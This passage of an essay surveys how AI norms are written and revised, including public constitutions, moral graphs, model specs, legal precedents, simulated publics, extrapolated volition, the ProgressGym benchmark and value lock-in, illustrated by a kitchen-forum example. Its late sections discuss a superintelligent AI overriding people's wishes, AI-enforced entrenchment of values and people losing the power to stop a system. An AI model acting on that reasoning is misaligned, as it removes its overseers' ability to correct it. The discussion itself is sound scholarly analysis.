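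*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the procedure is a kind of majority rule. The formula does stop the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one, since a statement that the larger group supports and the smaller one rejects scores close to zero. But it protects only groups that the software can detect from the votes. Fifty dissenters scattered across both groups would barely change either probability.

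The participants also deliberated little. They could vote on one another's statements but not reply to them, so nobody had to answer an objection. The researchers removed some statements as irrelevant, including one that the AI should "be up to date with all current events". They explained that keeping a model up to date takes more than changing its constitution.

### Interviews, stories and group statements

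Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also object to averaging people's opinions, because people's values improve as they meet new situations and an average discards what they have learned. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in replying, and summarised the answer on a "values card". One card was about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

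GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a character switches from living by one card to living by another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the kind of situation it applied to. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives a value a high score if other high-scoring values have arrows pointing to it. A value contributed by a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more people took part, although it slipped slightly in a plain count of votes.

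Afterwards, 89% of participants thought the graph was fair, even if others did not judge their own value the wisest, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. These are good results for questions about abortion. But the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to the stories it wrote. They acknowledge that the model could bias the results, and they left training a chatbot on the graph to later work.

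Participants in that study could accept or reject a story but not argue with it. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, lets people criticise its drafts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the drafts with the best predicted rankings, the members write criticisms of the winner, and the system drafts again. Participants in Britain preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups ended up less divided.

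This is the closest of these procedures to an exchange of reasons, though the members never address one another directly. It produces a statement that a group can endorse, but the experiments did not use those statements to train a chatbot's values. On the kitchen forum, such a system could summarise a long quarrel about the kettle review in a paragraph that most members would endorse, but somebody would still have to turn that paragraph into a rule.

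### How companies revise their principles

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to check the Spec against public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their ranking. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

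A researcher drafted some changes to the Spec after reading the participants' explanations, and a reasoning model drafted others and tested whether they would bring the Spec closer to people's rankings. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside. The participants gave reasons, which is an improvement on thumbs-up ratings. But they worked alone, did not have to weigh one principle against another, and never saw the proposed wording, so they could not object if it misrepresented what they meant.

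OpenAI sorted the proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, where the existing principles already supported what people wanted but the wording was loose. The forum's members could sort their own proposals this way, saying whether they think each one clarifies a principle or changes it. They would still disagree about rulings like the one on the catalogue posts, because the answer depends on how they read the old text.

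OpenAI revises its Model Spec fairly often. It published the document in May 2024, announced a major update in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), and revised it again in August 2026. According to the *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August revision clarified the rules on relational interactions with teenagers and on false premises, and removed guidance written for older models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Changes come from public complaints, problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. The writers usually aim to stay up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour.

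Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026, replacing a list of principles with an account of the reasons behind them. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's argument that a model needs to understand the reasons in order to handle new situations. The main argument for preferring deliberation to ratings is the same. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to generate training examples and rank answers.

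*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also consulted outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and intends to revise it as its understanding improves. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to go further and promise that it will always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and will say publicly if it overrides either of them.

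Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, when it had no comparable document in use. The 37-page draft concentrates on keeping people in control of advanced AI. Microsoft intends it to guide models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

All of these documents are easier to criticise than a reward model, because people can read them. But OpenAI and Anthropic both make the final decision about what their documents say. That may satisfy someone who values deliberation for the reasons it produces, since an outsider's good argument can still get into the text. If the point of deliberation is to give people authority over the norms, however, consultation is not enough. A forum's members might likewise object if the website's owner read their discussion and then wrote the rule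 himself.

### Agreed words still need interpreting

No matter who writes a principle, someone has to apply it to cases the writers did not foresee. Its words are as open to reinterpretation as those of Kripke's adder. OpenAI concedes that its Spec is "inherently underspecified". Its example is an instruction to fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could use to rank the same answers differently.

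*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such problems by generating more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and comparing the responses of twelve leading models. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The researchers found principles that contradicted one another, principles too coarse to separate good answers from mediocre ones, and wording that could be read in several ways.

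Difficult scenarios might cause both disagreement and violations even if the text were perfectly clear, so the correlation does not show that unclear wording was always at fault. It still gives developers an easy way to find passages worth rereading. The researchers also chose scenarios that force a trade-off, so their results don't show how often ordinary users run into one.

A model trained on a clear principle may still not follow it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier work had not investigated how closely models trained on a constitution follow each principle. In its tests, trained models did well on principles about what to avoid but struggled with principles about what to do. This is a concern for Huang and colleagues' public constitution, because more than half of its principles are about what to do, such as choosing the friendliest response.

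Seeking agreement can make the wording vaguer. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the statements that won broad support in the Polis exercise included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Hardly anyone would vote against the first, partly because it doesn't specify what the AI should do. A procedure that rewards agreement across groups will favour statements that each group can read in its own way, and the disagreements then return when someone has to apply those statements.

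Suppose the kitchen forum's members had discussed the kettle review in 2025 before the moderators ruled, and had agreed on the sentence "Only people who have used a product may praise it." Some supported it because readers need reviews based on first-hand experience. Others were sick of chatbot prose and hoped the rule would keep it out. A month later, a member who has used her toaster every morning for a year gives a chatbot four notes about the toaster and posts the review the chatbot writes.

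Members who care about experience will probably allow the review because she has used the toaster, though they may object to a line about the crumb tray, which she has never pulled out. Members who dislike chatbot prose will say that the praise isn't hers, because a chatbot that has never used the toaster wrote it. The agreed sentence fits both readings, as the old rulings fitted both readings of the ban on advertising.

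A transcript of the discussion would be more useful to a model than the sentence alone because it would show that the members had two reasons for the rule and never chose between them. A careful model could then recognise the toaster review as an open case and request clarification. A model trained only on the sentence would have to guess which reason mattered. This is a good reason to keep records of deliberation and train on them, but deliberation can reveal a disagreement without resolving it.

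### Rulings as precedents

Lawyers have long dealt with vague rules by adding decisions on particular cases. OpenAI compares its approach to law, noting that a written constitution cannot anticipate every case and that governments also need explicit rulings. The Model Spec therefore includes worked examples, usually a good and a bad answer to a hard prompt. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer starts on the plan, while the bad one insists on discussing the ethics of tobacco first. The example clarifies what "non-judgmental" means better than another paragraph of principle would.

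*Case Repositories* (2023), by Feng, Chen and colleagues, proposes building a collection of such cases. The process would start with questions that people might put to an AI system. Experts would say which features of the cases matter, a language model would generate variations, and members of the public would judge them. Klingefjord and colleagues object that a related proposal by Chen and Zhang, which supplements a constitution with directions for specific cases, requires somebody to decide in advance who the experts are. They argue that a moral graph can instead bring out expertise that nobody knew to look for.

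The forum could keep its own collection of rulings. For each disputed review, the moderators might record whether the reviewer had used the product, whether anyone had paid for the review, and whether a chatbot had written it. Suppose they allow the toaster review because the reviewer had a year's experience with the toaster and had checked every sentence. The forum would then have allowed one chatbot-written review that praised a product the reviewer knew well, after rejecting another that praised a kettle the reviewer had never used. Most later reviews will clearly resemble one of these two.

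Then a member uses a blender once. She asks a chatbot to summarise other people's reviews of it, agrees with every word, and posts the summary. Her case matches the toaster review on all three recorded features, but many members would feel that it has more in common with the kettle review. How much she had used the blender seems to matter, but nobody had recorded that. The moderators can add it as a feature, but ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 kinds of case, and the next dispute may depend on an eleventh feature. Brandom's common-law judges also have to decide which features of a case matter.

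Precedents still help. Each ruling leaves less room for disagreement about similar cases, and people can look it up and appeal to it. Precedents also limit what a later interpreter can plausibly claim, so after the toaster ruling, nobody can say that the forum has always banned chatbot prose.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for AI* (2025) tested two further ideas from law. The first was to rewrite rules on which reasonable interpreters disagreed, and the second was to give interpreters instructions for reading rules, like the canons that courts use for statutes. Across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, both methods made a panel of language models apply the rules more consistently.

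A panel's readings can be consistent and still wrong, however. Several models might all take "praise" to exclude anything a chatbot wrote, although no member of the forum had understood it that way. How much this matters depends on the kind of norm. If the forum only needs a convention, a predictable reading that members know about and can overturn may be as good as any other. But if the ban has a purpose, such as protecting readers from worthless recommendations, the panel can get it wrong, and someone has to compare its readings with that purpose.

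### Who takes part, and how long an agreement lasts

A procedure can have authority only over people who had some part in it. Huang and colleagues' participants were American adults who already knew of generative AI, and the researchers expect that other communities would choose different principles. OpenAI's participants came from more countries, but all could read English and about a third lived in the United States. A chatbot used almost everywhere will often answer people whom neither exercise represented.

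Even on the kitchen forum, it isn't obvious who should take part in the deliberation. Moderators enforce the rules and regulars write most of the reviews, but many of the people who rely on those reviews never post. They would lose most from fake praise and would probably not hear about the discussion. Manufacturers also have an interest, and they have more time and money to spend arguing than someone shopping for a kettle. They may dominate the discussion if the forum admits everyone with an interest, but if it admits only regulars, the resulting rule may suit reviewers more than readers.

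Klingefjord and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in politics. A vote can include everyone but collects little detail, while a court's opinion is detailed but comes from a small elite. They hope a shared graph can combine the breadth of a vote with the detail of a court's opinion. Anthropic consults an unusual kind of participant, its own models. A Claude model can point out an ambiguous sentence as well as a person can, but it learned some of its opinions from earlier versions of the company's guidance, so its approval is weak evidence that anybody else approves.

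Time raises a similar difficulty, because an agreement reflects what people thought when they made it. Huang and colleagues' participants voted in 2023, before most people had used an AI agent that could send email or spend money. OpenAI acknowledges that its method does not capture how principles "shift over time". It also says that training can lag behind the Model Spec, so a model may still follow the old wording after a new version is published.

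Repeating the exercise takes a lot of time. The moral graph study took a typical participant 15 minutes, so its 500 participants spent roughly 125 hours on three questions. If a chatbot handles ten thousand open cases a day, they can't each go to a group that size. It makes more sense to use deliberation for general principles and recurring disputes, and continual feedback for routine cases. Feedback could also show when an agreement is out of date. If members start to complain about deletions that the agreed rule clearly requires, the rule probably needs another discussion.

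The forum could also give each rule an expiry date, so that it lapses after a year unless the members renew it. Some legislatures do this with laws they are unsure about. An expiry date would stop a rule from surviving just because nobody got round to changing it, but every year members would have to defend even the rules that were working well.

### Simulated participants

If people's time is the main constraint, a developer might instead use a language model to simulate a thousand members of the public debating the matter. The simulation could run overnight and be repeated the next month. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether such a population keeps the values it is supposed to have.

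The 1,238 agents were based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. The respondents' answers placed each agent on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The agents then discussed 15 topics in pairs, such as the retirement age and limits on farmers' use of water, and kept a summary of each conversation in memory. Each agent had about six conversations on average. Another model judged which values an agent had expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history.

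| Model playing the agents | Agents that expressed their assigned values at the start | Agents whose values drifted afterwards | Moderate on both scales at the end (19.8% assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

Drift was low, but most agents did not express their assigned values in the first place. Moderates became much rarer, while the share of agents with traditional, survival-minded values rose from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%, depending on the model. A developer who checked only whether individual agents stayed consistent would have missed that the population no longer resembled the one in the survey.

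Instructions to be persuasive made the odds that an agent would misrepresent its assigned values three to five times as high. That is a bad sign for simulated deliberation, in which participants are supposed to try to persuade one another. Leaving out personal details such as age and religion helped two of the models considerably. In a smaller test with 82 agents, GPT-4o's figure rose to 71%. But without those details, a simulated public is less useful for finding out what older or religious people think.

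GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash are now old models, and Gemma-4-E4B is small. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate because judging someone's values from a conversation is partly subjective. Better models may well represent people more faithfully, but they would still rely on survey answers collected between 2017 and 2022, which are also a fixed corpus. An agent based on a 2018 respondent can guess what she would say about chatbot reviews, but she may have changed her mind since or never had a view.

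Even a faithful simulation would not have the authority of a real discussion. If the moderators told members that a thousand simulated members had approved the kettle rule, the real members could reasonably object that nobody had asked them. Simulations seem more useful for preparation. Moderators could use them to find ambiguous wording in a draft, or objections they had overlooked, before real people spend an evening on it.

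### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more manageable way to decide who should deliberate. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are a poor starting point. Preferences also change over time and across contexts, which makes them an unstable target for a general-purpose assistant. Combining many people's preferences adds further problems, because their interests conflict and some of their values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards.

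On this view, assistants in different roles can follow different standards, so the whole world doesn't have to agree on one set of values for one system. The kitchen forum might use one assistant to help moderators apply the ban, while a member uses another to help her write and a shopper uses a third to compare kettles. The moderators' assistant should treat the kettle review as the forum's rules require. The shopper's assistant should discount praise from people who have never used the kettle, whether or not the forum allows such praise. Each role concerns fewer people than a single system would, and they can revise its standards without reopening those for other roles.

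The outcome then depends largely on how the role is described. People may agree that a good writing assistant helps its user and does not help her deceive others, yet disagree about whether writing 300 words of praise for a kettle she has never used counts as deception. A general-purpose chatbot also changes roles within a single conversation, such as when it helps someone choose a kettle and then write about it. People who rely on the review have a stake in the writing assistant's standards, but they aren't its customers, so its developer has little commercial reason to include them in the negotiation.

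## The view that AI should aim at better norms than the current ones

Continual feedback and deliberation both keep a system close to what people currently accept. Some critics reject that aim because people have accepted terrible things. A chatbot in 1800 that matched average opinion among white Americans, and took in every change within a day, would still have treated slavery as a normal institution. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint in *ProgressGym* about current training methods, which learn from raters who share the moral blind spots of their time.

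Opinion can also change for the worse, and a system that follows every revision will follow the bad ones too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, lists some possible examples. Imprisonment has risen enormously. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that each example is disputable.

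The kitchen forum has a smaller failing of this kind in its moderators' favouritism towards long-standing members over newcomers.

Anyone who wants AI to aim at better norms than the current ones has to say what "better" means. Some appeal to moral truths that don't depend on any community. Others appeal to what people would endorse after ideal reflection, or to the direction of past moral progress.

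### Moral truths

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. They can therefore explain why slavery was wrong in 1800 without appealing to later opinion. On their view, the abolitionists would have been right even if they had lost. Realism also fits how people describe their own changes of mind. Someone who comes to oppose slavery usually says that she was mistaken before, not that the norm has changed.

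A person can be a realist about some norms and not others. A forum can reasonably permit affiliate links one year and forbid them the next, and an assistant there should keep up with the change. But if the moderators favour some members, a realist can say that this is unfair even if every member goes along with it.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) rejects fixed moral targets. It describes morality as a historically contingent way of coordinating people, so conduct that counts as moral can become immoral when risks and constraints change. A moral realist can accept much of this, since one principle may require different conduct in different conditions, but must deny that the principle itself is only a product of those conditions.

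Her practical difficulty is that developers have nowhere to look up moral truths. Text is an imperfect guide because, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out, authors usually write what their readers will find morally acceptable. Forethought adds that if realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, and they might not want to act on it. If a system reached such a conclusion, its developer would have trouble telling whether it had discovered a moral truth or malfunctioned.

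### Ideal reflection

People who doubt that there are such moral truths can still think that everyone makes moral mistakes, judged by what each person would want if they understood more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his choice without giving him what he wanted.

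Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the same idea to humanity. He proposed that an extremely powerful AI should work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. In Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree.

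Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so it is not a majority vote. In his original rules, the AI also needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it should trust an extrapolation less the harder it would be to explain to the people it concerns. He wanted people's extrapolated wishes to be able to rewrite the starting design, and he soon came to doubt that these rules belonged in it.

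This proposal is attractive because it corrects people by their own standards. The forum's moderators would be embarrassed if they compared the newcomers' posts they deleted with the regulars' posts they left up. An assistant could infer from this, without any theory of fairness, that the moderators didn't want to favour regulars.

Reflection is harder to define when it has to do more than supply missing facts. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would value it after some idealising process. The "because" separates this view from realism, which holds that people who reflect well discover what was valuable anyway. If there is no independent answer to discover, it is unclear which process counts as ideal.

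Reflective equilibrium is a well-known candidate for deciding which norms are better. A person adjusts her general principles to fit her judgments about cases, and those judgments to fit her principles, until the two agree. Carlsmith asks how much weight she should give to a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. A scientist can favour whichever balance tends to get the right answer. In reflective equilibrium, an answer is supposed to be right because the process produced it, so there is no independent right answer to test a balance against.

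The order of reflection may matter too. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Whether she should value her own interests above all then depends on whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. She could choose whichever process she now prefers, but her preferences about this may conflict as much as her other values do. Asking what she would prefer after ideal reflection is circular. Her approval of a process afterwards would also be weak evidence that it was a good one, since brainwashed people may sincerely approve of their brainwashing.

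This is the rule-following problem again. A person's present attitudes are a finite starting point, and different ways of reflecting extend them differently. Most ways of reflecting may lead to the same place, but Forethought doubts it. It compares present moral agreement to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are bound to be close together, but that is little evidence that they will still be close after a hundred miles.

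Carlsmith allows that a person's possible idealised selves might agree on plenty even if idealisation has no single endpoint. For example, few of them would devote themselves to eating bricks. That much agreement may rule out the forum's favouritism, but it probably doesn't settle the case of the kettle review. The moderators already know how the review came to be written. Further facts about kettles or chatbots might help them a little, but if the case is open in the way finitists think, they still have to make a decision. A simulation of wiser moderators could predict that decision or produce its own, but the members have not agreed to follow it.

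Yudkowsky anticipates something like this. He wants the AI to leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, and he expects humanity will have to reach some answers "the hard way, by making the decision". So if only an actual ruling can settle an open case, ideal reflection has no determinate result there, and a system that aims at such reflection should hand the case back. But if nearly all the idealised moderators would delete the review, a dispositionalist can reply that the case was never open.

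### A benchmark built from nine centuries of text

A third group would rather have AI learn from history. Societies have abolished slavery and given up many cruel punishments, and perhaps a system could learn how such changes happen and stay slightly ahead of the next one. Researchers can test this approach on past changes, and Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym to do so.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents, almost all in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on text from that century. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each century.

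The researchers treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent acting in a changing situation that it cannot see directly. At step n, people's values are in a state sₙ. The AI takes an action aₙ, such as asking a question, and gets an answer ωₙ, which is only indirect evidence of those values. Each step is a century long:

sₙ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₙ, aₙ)

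ωₙ₊₁ ~ O(· | sₙ₊₁, aₙ₊₁)

In the first line, the next state depends, with some randomness, on the present state and possibly on what the AI did. In the second, the AI's evidence depends on the new state and on what the AI asks. A utility function U then scores the whole run.

To compare values, the researchers put 5,104 questions to each model and condensed the answers into 19 numbers, covering such things as attitudes to deception and loyalty. Two models count as close if their lists of numbers point in similar directions. The benchmark has three tasks:

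- PG-Follow rewards an AI for matching each century's values as they change. Full marks are 8.
- PG-Predict gives more credit for matching later centuries, which the AI hasn't seen yet. Full marks are 45.
- PG-Coevolve lets influence run both ways. The researchers train the model of the human population on the AI's answers as well as on the next century's, then check how far the population has moved towards later values. Full marks are again 45.

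The simplest methods, which Qiu and colleagues call lifelong, retrain the AI on each new century's preferences. Extrapolative methods first forecast preferences and then train on the forecast. If ωₙ is +1 when the present century prefers one of two answers and −1 when it prefers the other, the forecasts are

first order, one century ahead: 2ωₙ − ωₙ₋₁

second order, two centuries ahead: 6ωₙ − 8ωₙ₋₁ + 3ωₙ₋₂

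so that the first continues a straight line and the second a quadratic curve. These formulas follow a theorem in the paper, whose defining equation, taken literally, gives curves one degree lower. The researchers combined each method with two kinds of training, one using a reward model and the other direct preference optimisation. In each century, the AI started either from its previous version or from the original model.

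| Method | Starts each century from | PG-Follow, reward model | PG-Follow, direct | PG-Predict, reward model | PG-Predict, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | previous version | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong | original model | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| First-order forecast | previous version | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| First-order forecast | original model | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
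| Second-order forecast | previous version | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
| Second-order forecast | original model | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

On the task of predicting future values, a method that makes no forecasts scored best. Forecasting helped when the researchers used a reward model and started afresh each century, but some of the lowest scores reflect training that left the AI unable to answer, which earned zero for that round. In PG-Coevolve, the second-order forecast with direct optimisation scored highest, at 38.96, just ahead of following with a reward model, at 38.65. Neither kind of forecast finished that task with a reward model.

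Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They ran the comparisons only on the smaller models and concede that their historical models reflect past values imperfectly. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval books, and another language model had tidied those books and put them into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies" people often think God appointed the king, wording that a medieval subject is unlikely to have used. On some groups of moral questions, the models for different centuries gave much the same answers, so a method could score well without tracking much change.

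The scoring also treats whatever came later as progress. The researchers chose this to avoid imposing their own view of what progress is. As a result, an AI scores as well on PG-Predict for anticipating factory farming as for anticipating the abolition of slavery. The test measures how well an AI predicts changes in values, and someone still has to judge which changes were improvements.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight than the Americans did on care and fairness, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each company's larger, more capable models differed more from the public than its smaller ones did. Someone who thinks history is moving towards care and fairness could call those models ahead of their time, while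 someone who thinks AI should track current norms would call them misaligned, and the measurements are consistent with both views.

### What counts as the same direction

Suppose a record shows that people accepted slavery in one century and condemned it in the next two, which ProgressGym would write as −1, +1, +1. A change that happens once and then lasts fits those three readings. So does the curve

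−1 + 3x − x²

where x is 0 for the earliest century. In the next century, the curve returns to −1, and in the one after that it falls to −5, a strong endorsement of slavery. The second-order formula also gives −5. Nobody would accept that continuation, because everyone already knows that slavery is wrong, but they did not learn it from those three readings.

More plausible continuations can also conflict. Forethought observes that society often stopped mistreating people because those people protested, went on strike and built movements. Much of that history fits both the rule "extend protection to those who can demand it" and the rule "extend protection to everyone who can suffer". Chickens can probably suffer but can't demand protection, so only the wider rule would cover the roughly 200 million that people slaughter each day. Laws against animal cruelty favour the wider rule, but the growth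 of factory farming favours the narrower one. Calling either rule "the same direction" requires a view about which similarities matter.

It is unsurprising that history seems to lead towards present values, because the people judging the trend got their values from it. Forethought suggests that if China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and people would probably see the change towards those values as progress too. Outside pressure can also change values. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

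MacAskill, interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, denies that moral progress is generally a random walk. He thinks good moral arguments are one influence on what people believe, though a weak one. If he is right, an AI system could try to learn which moral changes came from argument and which came from conquest or convenience. It would then need a way to tell which arguments were good, because a record of which arguments persuaded people doesn't show that.

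*Bounded Morality* (2026) addresses this by stipulating that moral progress means doing better by a fixed moral objective with the same resources. It does not claim that the objective is the correct one. This definition makes "better" precise, but somebody still has to choose the objective. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is also limited because it can strengthen or weaken attitudes people already have, but can't produce the new moral concepts that seem to have driven much of past progress. They suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy.

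A realist has a good reply to the problem of continuations. On her view, past moral change is evidence about truths that would hold without it, much as instrument readings are evidence about electrons, so she never claimed that the record determines the standard. If she is right, simplicity can be a guide to those truths, as Kripke allowed in physics, and continuing the record correctly becomes an ordinary problem of induction.

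The sceptic can still ask what makes "wrong" refer to one property and not to some gerrymandered alternative, as he asked about "plus". The realist needs an answer, perhaps one based on the kind of naturalness that Lewis proposed, but so does everyone else who uses words. A bigger problem for the realist is that she cannot tell a developer how to check a system's results.

### Reformers

In 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued that the US Constitution was a document of liberty if people interpreted it properly. Five years later, the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. Douglass rejected the dominant practice and claimed to understand the country's principles better than its judges did. Reformers often argue like this. *Of transcendancy of memes*, a passage on cultural values, explains how they can by describing justice as a demand that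 people have to spell out through their culture and that every existing version meets only imperfectly.

Suppose a long-standing member of the kitchen forum suspects the moderators of favouritism. She takes a newcomer's review that they deleted as advertising and reposts it word for word under her own name. It stays up for a week. Then she reveals what she did and argues that the ban on advertising never covered the review. The moderators delete it again and suspend her for reposting deleted material. Of the members who react, 90% side with the moderators.

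A system could treat majority reaction as the standard by scoring each act as

score = approving reactions / all reactions

and classing anything below 0.5 as a violation. Her protest scores 0.1. On the same day, a shop reposts its own deleted sales pitch, insists that it isn't advertising, and also gets 0.1. The system puts the reformer and the spammer in the same class. If most members come round to her side next year, the same protest will score perhaps 0.7, and the system will learn that such protests have become acceptable. At no point will it have represented her as right when most people thought she was wrong.

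A language model can draw on more information than this score contains. Its training text may include her post, the replies, and the moderators' statements that they treat everyone alike. From these it could infer that her argument relies on a principle the moderators accept, while the shop's doesn't. The problem arises when developers train the model to give the answers that most people approve of. If they instead reward it for assessing arguments, but measure an argument's quality by how many members it persuades, her argument will still lose to the shop's.

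Favouring dissenters in general wouldn't help, because most people who break a rule and deny it are more like the shop. Under each of the three targets, though, she could be right. A realist can say that the favouritism was unfair, and ideal reflection depends on what the moderators would think if they compared the posts. Extrapolation can support her only if earlier rulings were already moving towards her view, which is least likely when a reform has just begun.

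### Value lock-in and who decides

Value lock-in is the entrenchment of one period's values so that later change becomes slow or impossible. It is a central concern of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that values that seemed natural to most people in the past now look appalling, so present values probably include serious mistakes too. Values can also last a very long time once they take hold. *short summary of what we owe the future* gives his example of Confucianism, an obscure school of thought that became influential under China's Han dynasty and remained so for over a thousand years.

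Advanced AI could make entrenched values last much longer. Robin Hanson's critical review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes the reasoning in MacAskill's book at length. People can copy software exactly and move it to new machines, so an AI with fixed goals could run forever. If the values of the AI's rulers came to dominate the whole world, no competitor could displace them. MacAskill therefore wants humanity to keep its options open and, ideally, to spend a long period debating what is good before doing anything irreversible. He admits to a "lock-in paradox", since people would have to entrench some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a worse entrenchment.

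Hanson objects that a power strong enough to hold the world still for a long debate could freeze its values by itself. He also doubts that immortality makes values stable, because cities and nations outlive their members and their values change all the time. MacAskill continues to develop the argument in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. He lists AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and space settlement among the events that could fix humanity's course, though he isn't very confident that they will happen. MacAskill (2025) adds in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one.

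The risk of lock-in is a reason not to tie powerful systems to current opinions, and equally a reason not to let them enforce a forecast of future ones. If the forecast is wrong, enforcing it may silence the people who would have noticed the error. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming authority to legislate for humanity without its consent. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) adds that praising open-mindedness isn't enough if one pays little attention to people who seriously disagree about ends and means.

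Yudkowsky partly shares this worry. He thinks that when one person is helping another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI, because obeying people's mistaken wishes could destroy them. He also points out that many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and that interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. If Americans of 1800 could have vetoed the future, they might have blocked some of its best changes. But people who give up that veto also lose a way to stop a system that has gone wrong, and the further the system moves ahead of them, the less able they are to tell whether it has found better norms or gone wrong.

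The forum's assistant can show the moderators the two sets of posts side by side and ask whether they meant to treat them differently, rather than copy their favouritism or overrule them. It uses its forecast of what they would think on reflection to prompt that reflection, and the moderators still decide. But advice leaves power with those who already have it. An adviser to slaveholders in 1800 could have made every good argument against slavery and changed nothing, and the enslaved people, who had the most at stake, would have had no say in whether the slaveholders listened.

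## How well language models represent norms that change

How much a frozen model needs fresh feedback or new deliberation depends partly on how far it falls behind current norms. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly with surveys, because pollsters have asked the same questions for decades. Some tests measure how well a model represents current opinion, and others measure how well it represents changes in opinion over time. The second kind matters to anyone who hopes that a model can learn from past revisions how to make the next one.

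### Values in 40 countries

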